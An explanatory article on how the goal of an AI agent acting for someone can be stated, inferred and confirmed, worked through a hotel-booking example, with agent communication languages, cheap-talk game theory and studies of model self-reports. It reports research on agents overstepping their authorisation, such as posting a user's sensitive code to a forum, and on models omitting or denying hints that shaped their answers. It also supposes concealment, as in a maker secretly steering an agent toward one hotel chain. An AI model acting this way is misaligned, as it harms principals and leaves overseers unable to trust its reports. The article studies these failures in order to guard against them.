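# Verifying an agent's goal: what it states, what others infer and what they confirm

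## What is being verified, and between whom

Verifying an agent's goal means establishing what a program that acts for someone is trying to bring about, before anyone relies on it. This is needed when a person gives a task to a program that chooses its own steps, such as a travel assistant that searches, negotiates and pays. Companies now build such programs on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People therefore give these programs tasks in ordinary sentences, and the programs can deal with each other the same way.

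Under the American Law Institute's 2006 legal definition, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to software, a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The *counterpart* receives the agent's proposed goal and must decide whether to rely on it. The counterpart may be the principal, when the agent shows her a plan, or another agent. For example, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave describes Claude negotiating for one person with an agent that represents someone else. That other agent is not among those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. A *confirmer* answers yes or no to a proposed goal before the agent acts, and can be a person, a language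 model or a fixed program.

### A room in Lisbon

Ana asks her agent for a refundable room in Lisbon for two nights, at most 200 euros a night. The agent writes to a hotel's agent, "Book the cheapest room for these dates." It has left out "refundable" and the price limit, though omitting the limit may do no harm. Suppose the hotel has a non-refundable room at 120 euros a night and a refundable one at 160. Both are within Ana's limit, but her agent has asked for the cheaper one, which is not what she requested.

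Ana knows what she typed and why (for example, her meeting may move), but she has not seen the message to the hotel. Her agent has the text of her request, as long as that text stays in its working record, and whatever it has found out about prices. It has no information about the meeting because she never mentioned it. The hotel's agent has its own rooms and rates and the one sentence it received, and nothing in that sentence shows that a condition is missing. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems in which one language model hands work to another, describes the same kind of gap, where what one model has found out can be lost in the handoff unless it passes it on explicitly.

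A restriction on an agent's goal can disappear without an attacker or any intention to deceive. When an agent's record grows long, the software around it may replace the record with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines failures in which the summary kept the objective but left out a prohibition. The agent then did the forbidden thing, while its status messages stayed confident throughout. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar loss when one agent hands work to the next. In 1,296 trials, a reviewing model had correctly spotted an unmet condition, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff note, and a separate model call chose an action from it. When the note carried the condition over unchanged, no forbidden action followed. After compression through several stages, the condition was weakened or absent in 97.2% of trials,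 and 31.9% ended in a forbidden action. Often the note still mentioned the approval but described it as a "formality". The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers selected handoff styles that might weaken a condition, so these figures don't show how often conditions are lost in ordinary use.

### Why the goal is not in the code

With older agent software, the hotel could in principle have asked to see the program and found the goal in it. Programmers wrote the beliefs, goals and plans of classic agents explicitly, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology*.

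A language-model agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model can only produce text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains. To search or pay, it writes a request for a tool, and the program carries out the request and may feed the result back. The program's main loop takes up only 18 lines in Ark, a deliberately minimal coding agent that Valente (2026) built for *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. The loop prompts the model to choose a tool, runs that tool, records the output and repeats until the model outputs "finish" or the loop reaches its limit. These lines are the same whether the task is fixing a bug or renaming a variable, because the task is supplied from outside as text, alongside 33 lines of standing instructions. Someone reading Ark's code can therefore learn how it runs but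 almost nothing about its goal.

The prompt, the text that goes into the model, is better evidence, but it only records what somebody asked. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that what the principal meant may differ from what the agent understood, and that any difference affects everything the agent does afterwards. Some researchers try to examine the model's internal states instead. *PRISM* (2026) presents an interpreter that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, into a list of the instructions it is working under. Earlier methods often recovered only a small fraction of those instructions, or listed objectives that nobody had given. PRISM recovers substantially more, but it needs access to the model's internal states, which a hotel dealing with a stranger's agent is unlikely to have.

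### Three questions that look like one

Verifying an agent's goal can mean checking whether the agent pursues the goal it states (pursuit), whether that goal is the one the principal authorised (authorisation), or whether both parties understand the goal in the same way (shared meaning).

In the Lisbon case, Ana's agent states that it wants the cheapest room and is in fact looking for it, so pursuit is fine. The hotel's agent takes this to mean the room at 120 euros, as Ana's agent intends, so shared meaning is fine too. Authorisation fails, and the hotel's agent can't fix that by saying yes, because it never saw Ana's request.

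If the story were slightly different, the failure would be different too. If the agent had copied Ana's request word for word and then booked a flat across the river, it would have stated an authorised goal but not pursued it. If it had copied the request and followed it faithfully, but the hotel used "refundable" to mean a voucher towards a later stay while Ana expected her money back, the only failure would have been in shared meaning.

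Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, make a closely related distinction for security between whether an agent's overall objective is authorised and whether each action serves the objective the agent is currently pursuing. In their example, a shopping agent with a grocery budget orders an expensive blender. If the agent is still shopping for groceries, its objective is authorised but the purchase doesn't serve it. If it has drifted into general shopping, the purchase serves its objective, but nobody authorised that objective. They conclude that passing the check on the action means nothing for security when the objective behind it is unauthorised, which is very nearly Ana's situation.

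They also reviewed 45 tasks from two security benchmarks in which an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. For every task, an author could describe a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action. This is a lenient test, because only one person judged what was "plausible". Still, the result fits the hotel's problem, since many travellers do want the cheapest room.

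Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often authorisation fails while the work gets done. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authorisation. For each task they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions lay outside it, and they scored completion and overstepping separately. In one task, the principal lets the agent consult a forum about a compilation error. The agent reports the correct fix, but it has also posted sensitive code to the forum from the principal's account. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday tasks, because every test task was based on a known failure, which would tend to raise the figure. The scoring would tend to lower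 it, because it counts only the oversteps that the researchers had listed beforehand.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to engineers using "verified" both for an action that follows the rules and for one that does what the user wanted. A program can predict whether a payment will stay within a budget and later check whether it did. They argue that a match with the user's intent can't be confirmed in this way, because her state of mind is not observable and her later feedback depends partly on how things turned out. They want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an estimate of the match with intent that is clearly marked as uncertain.

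That seems right for wishes Ana never expressed but too sweeping for those she put in writing. Ordinary code can test conditions such as "refundable" and "200 euros" if someone has passed them along in a form it can read. It can't test her unstated wishes. Anthropic distinguishes what a person asks for now from the final goal behind it and from background standards the person might not think to mention even if asked. Ana, for example, presumably does not want a bunk in a room for eight. A proposal could offer her one and still satisfy every word of her request, and no control over permissions would prevent that. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes such a control layer, concedes that the layer limits the authority an agent can use but does not determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

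Research on conversation distinguishes acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) applies this distinction to shared meaning between users and agents. In its hypothetical example, a user in New York wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent replies that it takes this to mean a flight from LaGuardia to Washington's National airport for under 400 dollars, leaving between nine and six. The user can then correct that interpretation, for instance by accepting Kennedy airport if it saves at least 100 dollars. If the agent had replied only "Understood", it would have acknowledged her request without giving her an interpretation to correct.

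### Stated, inferred and confirmed goals

The counterpart can accept the goal as the agent states it. The hotel's agent reads "book the cheapest room for these dates" and treats that as the goal. A *stated goal* may be free text like this or a set of fields, such as price limit and refundability. An empty field is easier to notice than a missing word. This approach takes almost no effort, but the agent that lost "refundable" also wrote the statement, so the requirement is missing there too.

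A monitoring program can also infer the goal from the agent's actions. Suppose it sees Ana's agent sort the rooms by price and never open the cancellation terms, and concludes that the agent is after the lowest price. This *inferred goal* correctly describes what the agent is doing. The monitor must compare it with Ana's request to find out that the agent should be doing something else, and requests are often loose. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of "fix this bug", which leaves too much open for any later check to settle the borderline cases.

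Someone can also answer yes or no before the agent pays. The value of this *confirmation* depends on who gives it and what information they have. Ana can compare the proposal with her wishes if she reads it and if the question mentions the cancellation terms. The hotel's agent can confirm that the room is free and that it has understood the sentence. A second language model can compare the proposal with Ana's request only if someone supplies the request. A fixed program can compare the proposal with a mandate, a signed record of what Ana has authorised.

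Wang and colleagues surveyed the methods that 21 deployed agent systems used as of April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions as they came up, 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write policies. None had a model check every later action against the user's prompt. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human participation is the more fundamental method. It may be, but adoption also reflects cost and habit, and these figures do not show that the approvals catch unwanted actions.

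### How a check goes wrong

A confirmer makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a goal the principal did not authorise, such as booking the non-refundable room. It makes a *false rejection* when it refuses a goal the principal did authorise. For example, Ana's agent might propose the refundable room at 160 euros a night, and the confirmer might add up the two nights, compare 320 with 200 and say no. A confirmer that tests only pursuit or shared meaning can do so perfectly and still make a false acceptance.

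The *catch rate* is the share of wrong goals that a confirmer refuses:

catch rate = wrong goals refused ÷ all wrong goals

A confirmer that refuses eight out of ten wrong goals has a catch rate of 80%, and the other 20% are false acceptances. A confirmer that refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a fair description must also include the share of right goals refused. Overall accuracy is also misleading on its own, because if five proposals in a hundred are wrong, a confirmer that accepts every proposal is right 95 times without catching any wrong goals.

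The two mistakes are linked in practice. Bhatia and Neuman note that a threshold that is too lax does visible harm, while one that is too strict interrupts people so often that they start approving without reading.

A good outcome can also hide a false acceptance. When Sun and colleagues told the acting model to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoff notes were as defective as before. If the cheapest room in Lisbon happened to be refundable that week, Ana would be content, and her agent would propose the wrong goal again for her next trip.

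*Hallucination* is output that a language model presents as fact although nothing in its input or in the world supports it. A confirming model hallucinates if it answers "Ana has approved a non-refundable rate" when she has not, whereas dropping "refundable" is an omission. Usage varies a good deal. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and notes that researchers on summarisation apply it to any passage that the source does not support, even a true one. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) extends the term from sentences to fictitious or mistaken operations.

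OpenAI's explanation is that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. On one set of factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Their accuracy was similar, at 24% and 22%. A confirmer that may answer only yes or no has to guess whenever it does not know.

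## What an agent's own statement can establish

Ana's agent sent the hotel's agent an ordinary sentence, "Book the cheapest room for these dates." The hotel's agent had to work out whether this was an instruction, an opening bid or a question about which rooms were free. In the 1990s, researchers tried to remove this kind of doubt by requiring agents to label each message with its purpose.

### Messages with a declared purpose

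The labels came from speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a way of acting. Saying "the door is open" usually informs someone, while saying "open the door" makes a request. Human listeners have to infer which act the speaker means, but in an agent language the sender labels the act at the start of the message.

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a research effort that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in the late 1980s. A KQML message has a label, a sender, a receiver and some content. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* that the label "tell" marks an attempt to change what the receiver believes, while "achieve" marks an attempt to change its goals. In the early 1990s, France Télécom developed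 another language, Arcol, for a system in which a program converses with a human user. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* proposed Arcol as a standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, modelled its own language, FIPA-ACL, closely on Arcol.

The standard FIPA (2002) library defines 22 labels for messages, including "inform", "request", "propose", "refuse" and "confirm". "Confirm" marks a statement to someone the sender believes is unsure of it, not approval of a goal. The closest label to approval is "accept-proposal", with which an agent tells a proposer that it wants the proposed action done.

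### The conditions for "inform"

FIPA defined each label by what the sender must believe and intend. Suppose the hotel's agent sends Ana's agent an "inform" with the content "a refundable room is free". The message is proper only if the following hold:

1. The hotel's agent believes that a refundable room is free. This is the *sincerity condition*.
2. The hotel's agent intends Ana's agent to come to believe it too.
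3. The hotel's agent does not already believe that Ana's agent has a view on the matter, even a tentative one.

In FIPA's notation, with i as the sender, j as the receiver and φ as the content, the preconditions are

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

and the intended effect is B_j φ. Here B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but leans one way. The intention is missing from the formula because a separate rule of the logic supplies it: an agent that intends to send a message also intends its effect.

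The third condition keeps the labels distinct, since FIPA provides "confirm" for a receiver who is unsure and "disconfirm" for one who is mistaken. It does not require the sender to find out what the receiver knows. Oddly, an agent that closes a deal by repeating the agreed price breaks the condition, because it believes the other side already knows the price.

On receiving the message, Ana's agent may conclude that the hotel's agent believes a room is free and wants Ana's agent to believe it too. According to FIPA, whether Ana's agent then believes that a room is free depends on how much it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. KQML's "tell" is more limited, since under Labrou and Finin's definition, as reproduced by Vieira and colleagues, the act is complete once the receiver knows that the sender believes the content.

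FIPA defines statements of intention using "inform". An agent that sends "agree" informs the receiver that it intends to perform an action once some condition holds. An agent that sends "propose" informs the receiver that it will adopt such an intention if the receiver wants the action done and the condition is met. FIPA's example is an agent proposing to sell 50 boxes of plums for 5 dollars. A stated goal is therefore a report about the sender's mind, and the sincerity condition requires the sender to believe that it has the intention it reports.

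The logic also guarantees that the sender is right about this, because the agents it models are "perfectly in agreement with their own mental attitudes". Such an agent could misreport its goal but could never be mistaken about it. This is a strong assumption to make about a language model, and researchers have since measured how accurately models report on themselves. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but places such cases outside the standard.

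FIPA was more careful about messages that pass through an intermediary. Under strong proxying, an agent that relays an "inform" must itself believe the content. Under weak proxying, it need not believe the content, but it can then only inform the receiver that the original sender intends the message to go out. In the Lisbon example, if Ana's agent writes "Ana wants the cheapest room" without believing it, the agent breaks the rule for "inform". If the agent believes it because it has lost the word "refundable", it meets the sincerity condition but still misleads the hotel.

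### Why an outsider cannot test the conditions

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* builds on his 1998 objection that these definitions make the meaning of communication, which is public, depend on private beliefs and intentions. If the hotel's agent reports a free room and there is none, others should be able to find out whether it broke the rules of the language or made an honest mistake, but they can't without access to the agent's internal construction. Singh adds that access would not be enough, because existing theories do not assign a unique set of beliefs to a program even when its full design is known.

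Suppose an inspector reads the code of the hotel's agent, looking for a list named "beliefs". Most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists might still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. If the inspector doesn't require a list, there is no basis for choosing between claims about what the program believes, and the inspector has to rely on the maker's assurance that it complies. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software inside a wrapper that sends KQML or FIPA messages. No definition states when the old software believes anything, so no one can prove that its messages are sincere.

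Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, turned the complaint into a formal problem by asking whether an independent observer could determine if an agent conforms to the meaning of the language it uses. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) explains what the observer would have to prove. The language attaches a condition to each message, and the program must satisfy that condition whenever it sends the message. Each condition is therefore a software specification, and computer scientists have methods for proving that programs meet specifications. But those methods work on the states of a program, whereas FIPA's conditions mention beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute those to an arbitrary program. FIPA requires agents that claim to conform to its standard to behave as the definitions prescribe,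 but acknowledges in the same document that it has not solved the problem of testing whether they do.

Wooldridge's own remedy was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that an observer can define from program states. A program's state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the contents of its memory. The program knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation in which the program would be in that state. Suppose the hotel's agent has a variable "free", which it sets to 1 only after reserving a room in the database and resets before releasing the room. Whenever "free" is 1, there is a room, so the agent knows this and may send its "inform" message. If the agent had instead copied the value from yesterday's list, "free" could be 1 when there was no room. Sending the message would then break the rule, even if the message happened to be true.

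This makes the condition testable, in principle, for anyone who has the code and a model of everything around it. A hotel that deals with a stranger's agent has neither. If the agent is built on a language model, the code would not be enough, because its messages also depend on billions of numbers set in the model's training. Even the intended effect of "inform" is hard to locate in such an agent. Bădică and colleagues point out that telling a language model a fact does not update any store of beliefs. The model can use the fact in the current session, but not in the next user's.

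Vieira and colleagues instead defined belief, desire and intention precisely for agents written in one programming language, AgentSpeak. They acknowledge that this limits their results to AgentSpeak agents. That limit is reasonable within one organisation, but the definitions do not help agents from different makers that meet for the first time.

### Messages as public commitments

Singh proposed defining a message by the commitment it creates. Anyone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it. Similarly, an agent that informs another becomes answerable for what it said. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that agent x is committed to agent y, within the group G, that p holds. The group is the setting whose rules apply, such as a marketplace.

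Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he has each message stake three claims: that it is true, that it is sincere and that the sender is justified in making it. Applied to Lisbon, his definitions come out like this:

| Message | Claim about the world | Claim about the sender's mind | Claim to be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform: "A refundable room is free" | There is such a room | The hotel's agent believes it | The hotel's agent has reason to know it |
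| Promise: "We will hold it until six" | The hotel will hold the room | The hotel's agent intends this | The hotel's agent can make it happen |
| Permit: "You may charge the card" | A charge may go ahead | Ana's agent does not intend to prevent it | Ana's agent has the authority to allow it |

An observer can test the claims about the world by looking. If the hotel sells the room to someone else at five, the observer can tell from the messages and the time of the sale that it has broken its promise. The observer records the commitments that agents create, change and discharge, without having to inspect the agents' internals. For the claims to be justified, Singh relies on an external authority within the group. This matters for authorisation because "you may charge the card" now includes the claim that Ana's agent has the right to say so, which a third party could look up. If the commitments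 are signed, the third party can do this without trusting either agent.

A "request" commits the receiver only if the receiver accepts it or has already agreed to honour such requests. Without one of these, Ana's agent cannot put the hotel under an obligation by asking.

Under this approach, a sender still commits itself to being sincere, but Singh accepts that in open systems, where agents come from different makers and serve different interests, nobody can safely determine whether it is. Contradictory statements may expose an insincere agent, but a careful one won't make any. The hotel's agent can therefore hold Ana's agent to "we will pay 120 euros" but can't be certain why it wants the room.

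Singh's formula for a promise requires only that the promised thing happens at some point in the future. This implies a problem he doesn't dwell on. Without a deadline, no observation can show that an agent has broken its promise, because it might still keep it later. "We will refund you" is in this respect a much weaker statement than "we will refund you by Friday".

Ana is also at a disadvantage if public convention fixes the meaning of a message, because her agent's request then counts as a request for the cheapest room even though she wanted something else. Once the agent accepts the room at 120 euros, the record will show a commitment that both sides understood, and the hotel has good reason to insist on it. Ana can still dispute the claim to be justified, on the grounds that her agent had no authority to accept a non-refundable rate.

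*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many modern approaches prefer publicly observable meanings of this sort because the internal states of independently built agents are hidden. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol gives a long-running task public states such as "completed", "failed" or "input-required", while the agents' internal logic stays private. These labels describe the task's progress. To express the goal itself, agents built on language models mostly rely on natural language, which Bădică and colleagues observe brings back the ambiguity that the formal languages had tried to avoid.

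### How much a costless statement can convey

A commitment to tell the truth deters lying only if somebody can detect the lie and penalize it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the case in which nobody can. One party knows a fact and can say anything about it, and nobody checks or penalizes the statement. The other party hears the statement and acts on it.

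Suppose the hotel is full and its agent asks how urgent Ana's booking is so it can decide how high to place her on the waiting list. Let t be the true urgency, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and let a be the priority the hotel's agent gives her. The hotel's agent wants the priority to match the urgency, so its loss is (a − t)². Ana's agent wants her priority to be slightly higher than the urgency, so its loss is (a − t − b)². Here b is the sender's *bias*, the gap between the priorities the two agents would choose if both knew t. Both agents know b, but only Ana's agent knows t.

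Honest reporting of exact numbers cannot last here. If the hotel's agent believed every number, Ana's agent would report t + b and get the priority it wanted. The hotel's agent would expect this and discount the number, which would give Ana's agent a reason to exaggerate further. Coarse answers such as "low", "middle" and "high" can stay honest, because overstating by one step may raise the priority more than even Ana's agent would like.

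The cut-points between the answers follow from this. On hearing an answer, the hotel's agent chooses the midpoint of the interval that the answer stands for. At a cut-point, Ana's agent must be indifferent between the answers on either side, or it would move the cut. Its preferred priority there, the cut-point plus b, must therefore lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints. Working this out shows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length d and there are N of them, their lengths add up to

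N·d + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d must be greater than zero, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

If b = 0.05, three intervals give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, and four give 1.2, so a message can distinguish at most three intervals. The lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15 and the next is 0.2 longer, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15. "Low" then covers about an eighth of the scale and "high" more than half. If Ana's agent answers "0.62", the hotel's agent can conclude only that the urgency is above 7/15.

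The table gives the largest possible number of intervals for several values of b. It also shows the hotel's expected squared error as a share of the error with no message.

| Bias b | Intervals | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.20, an answer separates only the least urgent tenth of cases from the rest. At 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1, and the hotel's agent learns nothing by asking. These are upper limits on how much an answer can convey. However small the bias is, if the hotel's agent ignores all answers, Ana's agent has no reason to choose its words with care, and the hotel's agent is then right to ignore them.

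The model is useful for choosing questions, even though a real hotel doesn't know b exactly and urgency doesn't come on a scale from 0 to 1. How far the hotel can trust an answer depends on what its agent will do with it. If the hotel's agent uses the answer to decide when to have the room ready, both sides want much the same thing, and the hotel can take the answer nearly at face value. If it uses the answer to assign a place in the queue, some exaggeration is likely. If it uses the answer only to set the price, Ana's agent will say "not urgent" every time, because it wants the lowest price however urgent the trip is. This last case lies outside Crawford and Sobel's formula, which assumes that both sides want a higher a when t is higher, but the result is the same as when the bias is large.

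The same reasoning applies between Ana and her own agent if, for example, its maker earns a commission on more expensive rooms. It doesn't apply to the missing "refundable", because Ana's agent had nothing to gain by leaving the word out. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth and may distort it.

### When a statement of intent is credible

Urgency is a fact about Ana's situation, but a stated goal is about what the agent will do, and the agent can still change its mind after stating it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes a two-part test for such statements. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

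Suppose Ana's agent writes, "The guest will arrive at eleven at night." If the hotel believes this and keeps the desk open, Ana is happy to arrive then. If she were really coming at three in the afternoon, her agent would gain nothing by saying eleven, and her room might not be ready. For these two reasons, the hotel can rely on the statement without knowing anything about how the agent works.

Now suppose Ana's agent writes, "Hold the refundable room until six and we will book it." If the hotel holds the room, the agent may well want to book it, so the statement is self-committing. But an agent that is still comparing five other hotels would also like this one to hold a room. Either way, the agent wants the hotel to believe the statement, so the hotel can't tell from the statement alone whether the agent is a serious buyer or is keeping its options open. A deposit would help the hotel tell,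 because it makes the statement costly for an agent that doesn't mean it.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a sharper example that Robert Aumann constructed in 1990. Two players each choose between a joint venture and a safe option. If both join the venture, each gets 9. If only one joins, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. If both stay safe, each gets 7. Before they choose, one of them announces, "I will join." If the other believes it and joins, the speaker does best by joining too, since 9 is more than 8. But a speaker who means to stay safe also prefers the other to join, since 8 is more than 7. Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin saw merit in this argument but suspected that talking would still help the players reach the joint venture. Their doubt seems fair, since the speaker has little reason to plan on staying safe once it expects the other to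 join. The hotel's position is worse, because an agent that finds a better room elsewhere does gain by walking away.

Both parts of the test concern the speaker's interests, so the hotel's agent has to know roughly what Ana's agent stands to gain. It often will, because guests' interests in arrival times and cancellation terms are easy to guess. The interests of an agent whose principal is unknown, or one that has drifted from its task, are much harder to judge.

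A statement that fails the test is still useful. An agent can write down its goal with almost no effort, and can specify an exact price and time. Anyone who keeps the statement can compare it with what the agent does next, even if they didn't believe it at first. If Ana's agent has stated that it wants the cheapest room and then turns down the room at 120 euros, the hotel's agent knows that either the statement or the conduct needs explaining. Ana can also compare the statement with her own request and notice that it leaves out "refundable".

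A vague statement is of little use for verifying an agent's goal. Nearly anything the agent might do would fit "find a good room", but most of it would not fit "a refundable room, two nights, at most 200 euros a night, booked by Friday".

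## How accurately language models report their goals and actions

An exact statement helps the hotel only if it is accurate. FIPA's logic assumed that an agent is never mistaken about its own beliefs and intentions. A language model generates statements about itself the same way it generates any other text, and those statements may or may not depend on what drives the rest of its behaviour.

Suppose Ana's agent writes, "I will book the cheapest refundable room", and then books a non-refundable one. The model may have lacked *access* to a tendency to favour low prices, so that the tendency affected the booking but not what the model wrote about itself. The agent may instead have had an *unkept intention*, where the statement matched its plan at the time but it later did something else. Or there may have been *concealment*, where the model wrote a statement that hid relevant information it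 had, for instance because the agent's maker had told it to favour one hotel chain and not to say so. Only concealment involves the kind of motive to mislead that Crawford and Sobel modelled.

A model's report may not match its behaviour because the model didn't carry out a stated intention, lacked access to a cause of its behaviour, or concealed that cause, and researchers need different experiments to test these explanations. An observer can detect an unkept intention by comparing an earlier statement with a later record of what the agent did. To find out whether a report leaves out a cause, a researcher can change something that affects the model's behaviour and check whether the report mentions it. An omission alone doesn't show whether the model lacked access to the information or concealed it. To establish concealment, the researcher must also show that the model had the information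 when it wrote the report, ideally by eliciting the same information under other conditions.

### Habits, and how models describe them

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models do with what they say they usually do. It defined 23 kinds of habit, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. Eighteen models carried out 86 everyday tasks three times each with a simulated user, and a language model labelled every run without seeing which model had produced it. Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options in a different order each time. A model's score is the share of the 23 habits for which its most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour.

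The average score was 50.9%, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 34.8% (8 of 23 habits), and GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest at 69.6% (16 of 23). Larger models didn't reliably score higher. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 52.2%, while the 31-billion-parameter version scored 43.5%.

The questions are about typical behaviour rather than a plan for a particular task, and they cover harmless matters such as the use of decorative symbols. The models therefore had little to conceal, so the mismatches suggest that they lacked access to information about their own behaviour. However, a model that described how a good assistant should behave would make similar errors. Some mismatches may also come from labelling errors, since the labelling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in only 83.5% of the cases used to check it.

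When a model predicts its own habits better than chance, this is only limited evidence of self-knowledge, because different models behave rather alike. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, the average pair scored 0.80. A model could therefore beat chance by describing a typical assistant, without any information about itself. A stricter test would also ask each model to predict another model's habits and check whether it predicts its own more accurately.

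If no refundable room costs less than 200 euros, Ana's agent can explain the conflict and offer an alternative, or it can drop a condition without making this clear. GPT and Claude models mostly did the first, while Qwen's and especially Google's models more often did the second. Ana can easily ask the agent in advance which it would do, but she would learn more by testing it on a few impossible bookings.

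### Moving the report without moving the behaviour

A questionnaire and a task give a model different text, so a mismatch between its answers and its choices might come from the wording. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) got around this with activation steering. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activations while it ran. They could then apply the same direction both when the model answered a questionnaire and when it made a choice.

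The researchers used four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In two games, one with cards and one with a balloon, the models chose how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it. In two questionnaires, the models rated their own personality and their willingness to take risks. The researchers built directions from several sources and counted an effect only if it was well beyond what random directions produced.

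| Source of the direction | Tests in which risk-taking in the games moved | Tests in which self-reported risk-taking moved |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a broad personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the games | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Only the instructions seemed to affect both reported and actual risk-taking. But much of their effect on the games came from superficial cues, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities, and only 32% of the effect remained after the researchers removed those cues. The researchers could also combine a direction that changed choices with one that changed reports, and reverse one of the two. In 69–89% of these reversed combinations, depending on the model, either reported or actual risk-taking rose while the other fell.

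The models were given no reason to hide anything, so the experiment concerns their access to their own tendencies rather than deception. What a model reports about its caution and how cautiously it plays depend on largely separate internal directions. The researchers produced this split deliberately, in small models and for a single trait, so the result doesn't show how often it arises on its own. Developers commonly adjust a model to be more careful and then check by asking whether it is careful, but the adjustment may have changed only the model's answer and not its behavior.

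### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ana might read it to see what goal her agent is pursuing. Researchers test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and examining the cases in which the hint affected the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, by Chen and colleagues, which used six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader can't treat length as a sign of completeness.

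Some models denied seeing a hint they had used, rather than just failing to mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although its answer demonstrably drew on one. This denial doesn't establish concealment, because a model that couldn't detect the hint's influence on its answer could write the same sentence.

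*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the "thinking" text that a model writes first with the answer it then gives the user. In a keyword analysis, 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. When the hint appears only in the thinking text, lack of access to it can't explain why the answer omits it. Concealment could, but so could brevity, since answers normally leave out most of the reasoning behind them. The keyword count can also overstate disclosure, because a text can mention a hint without saying that the model followed it. The hotel's agent usually can't make this comparison because it receives only the answer.

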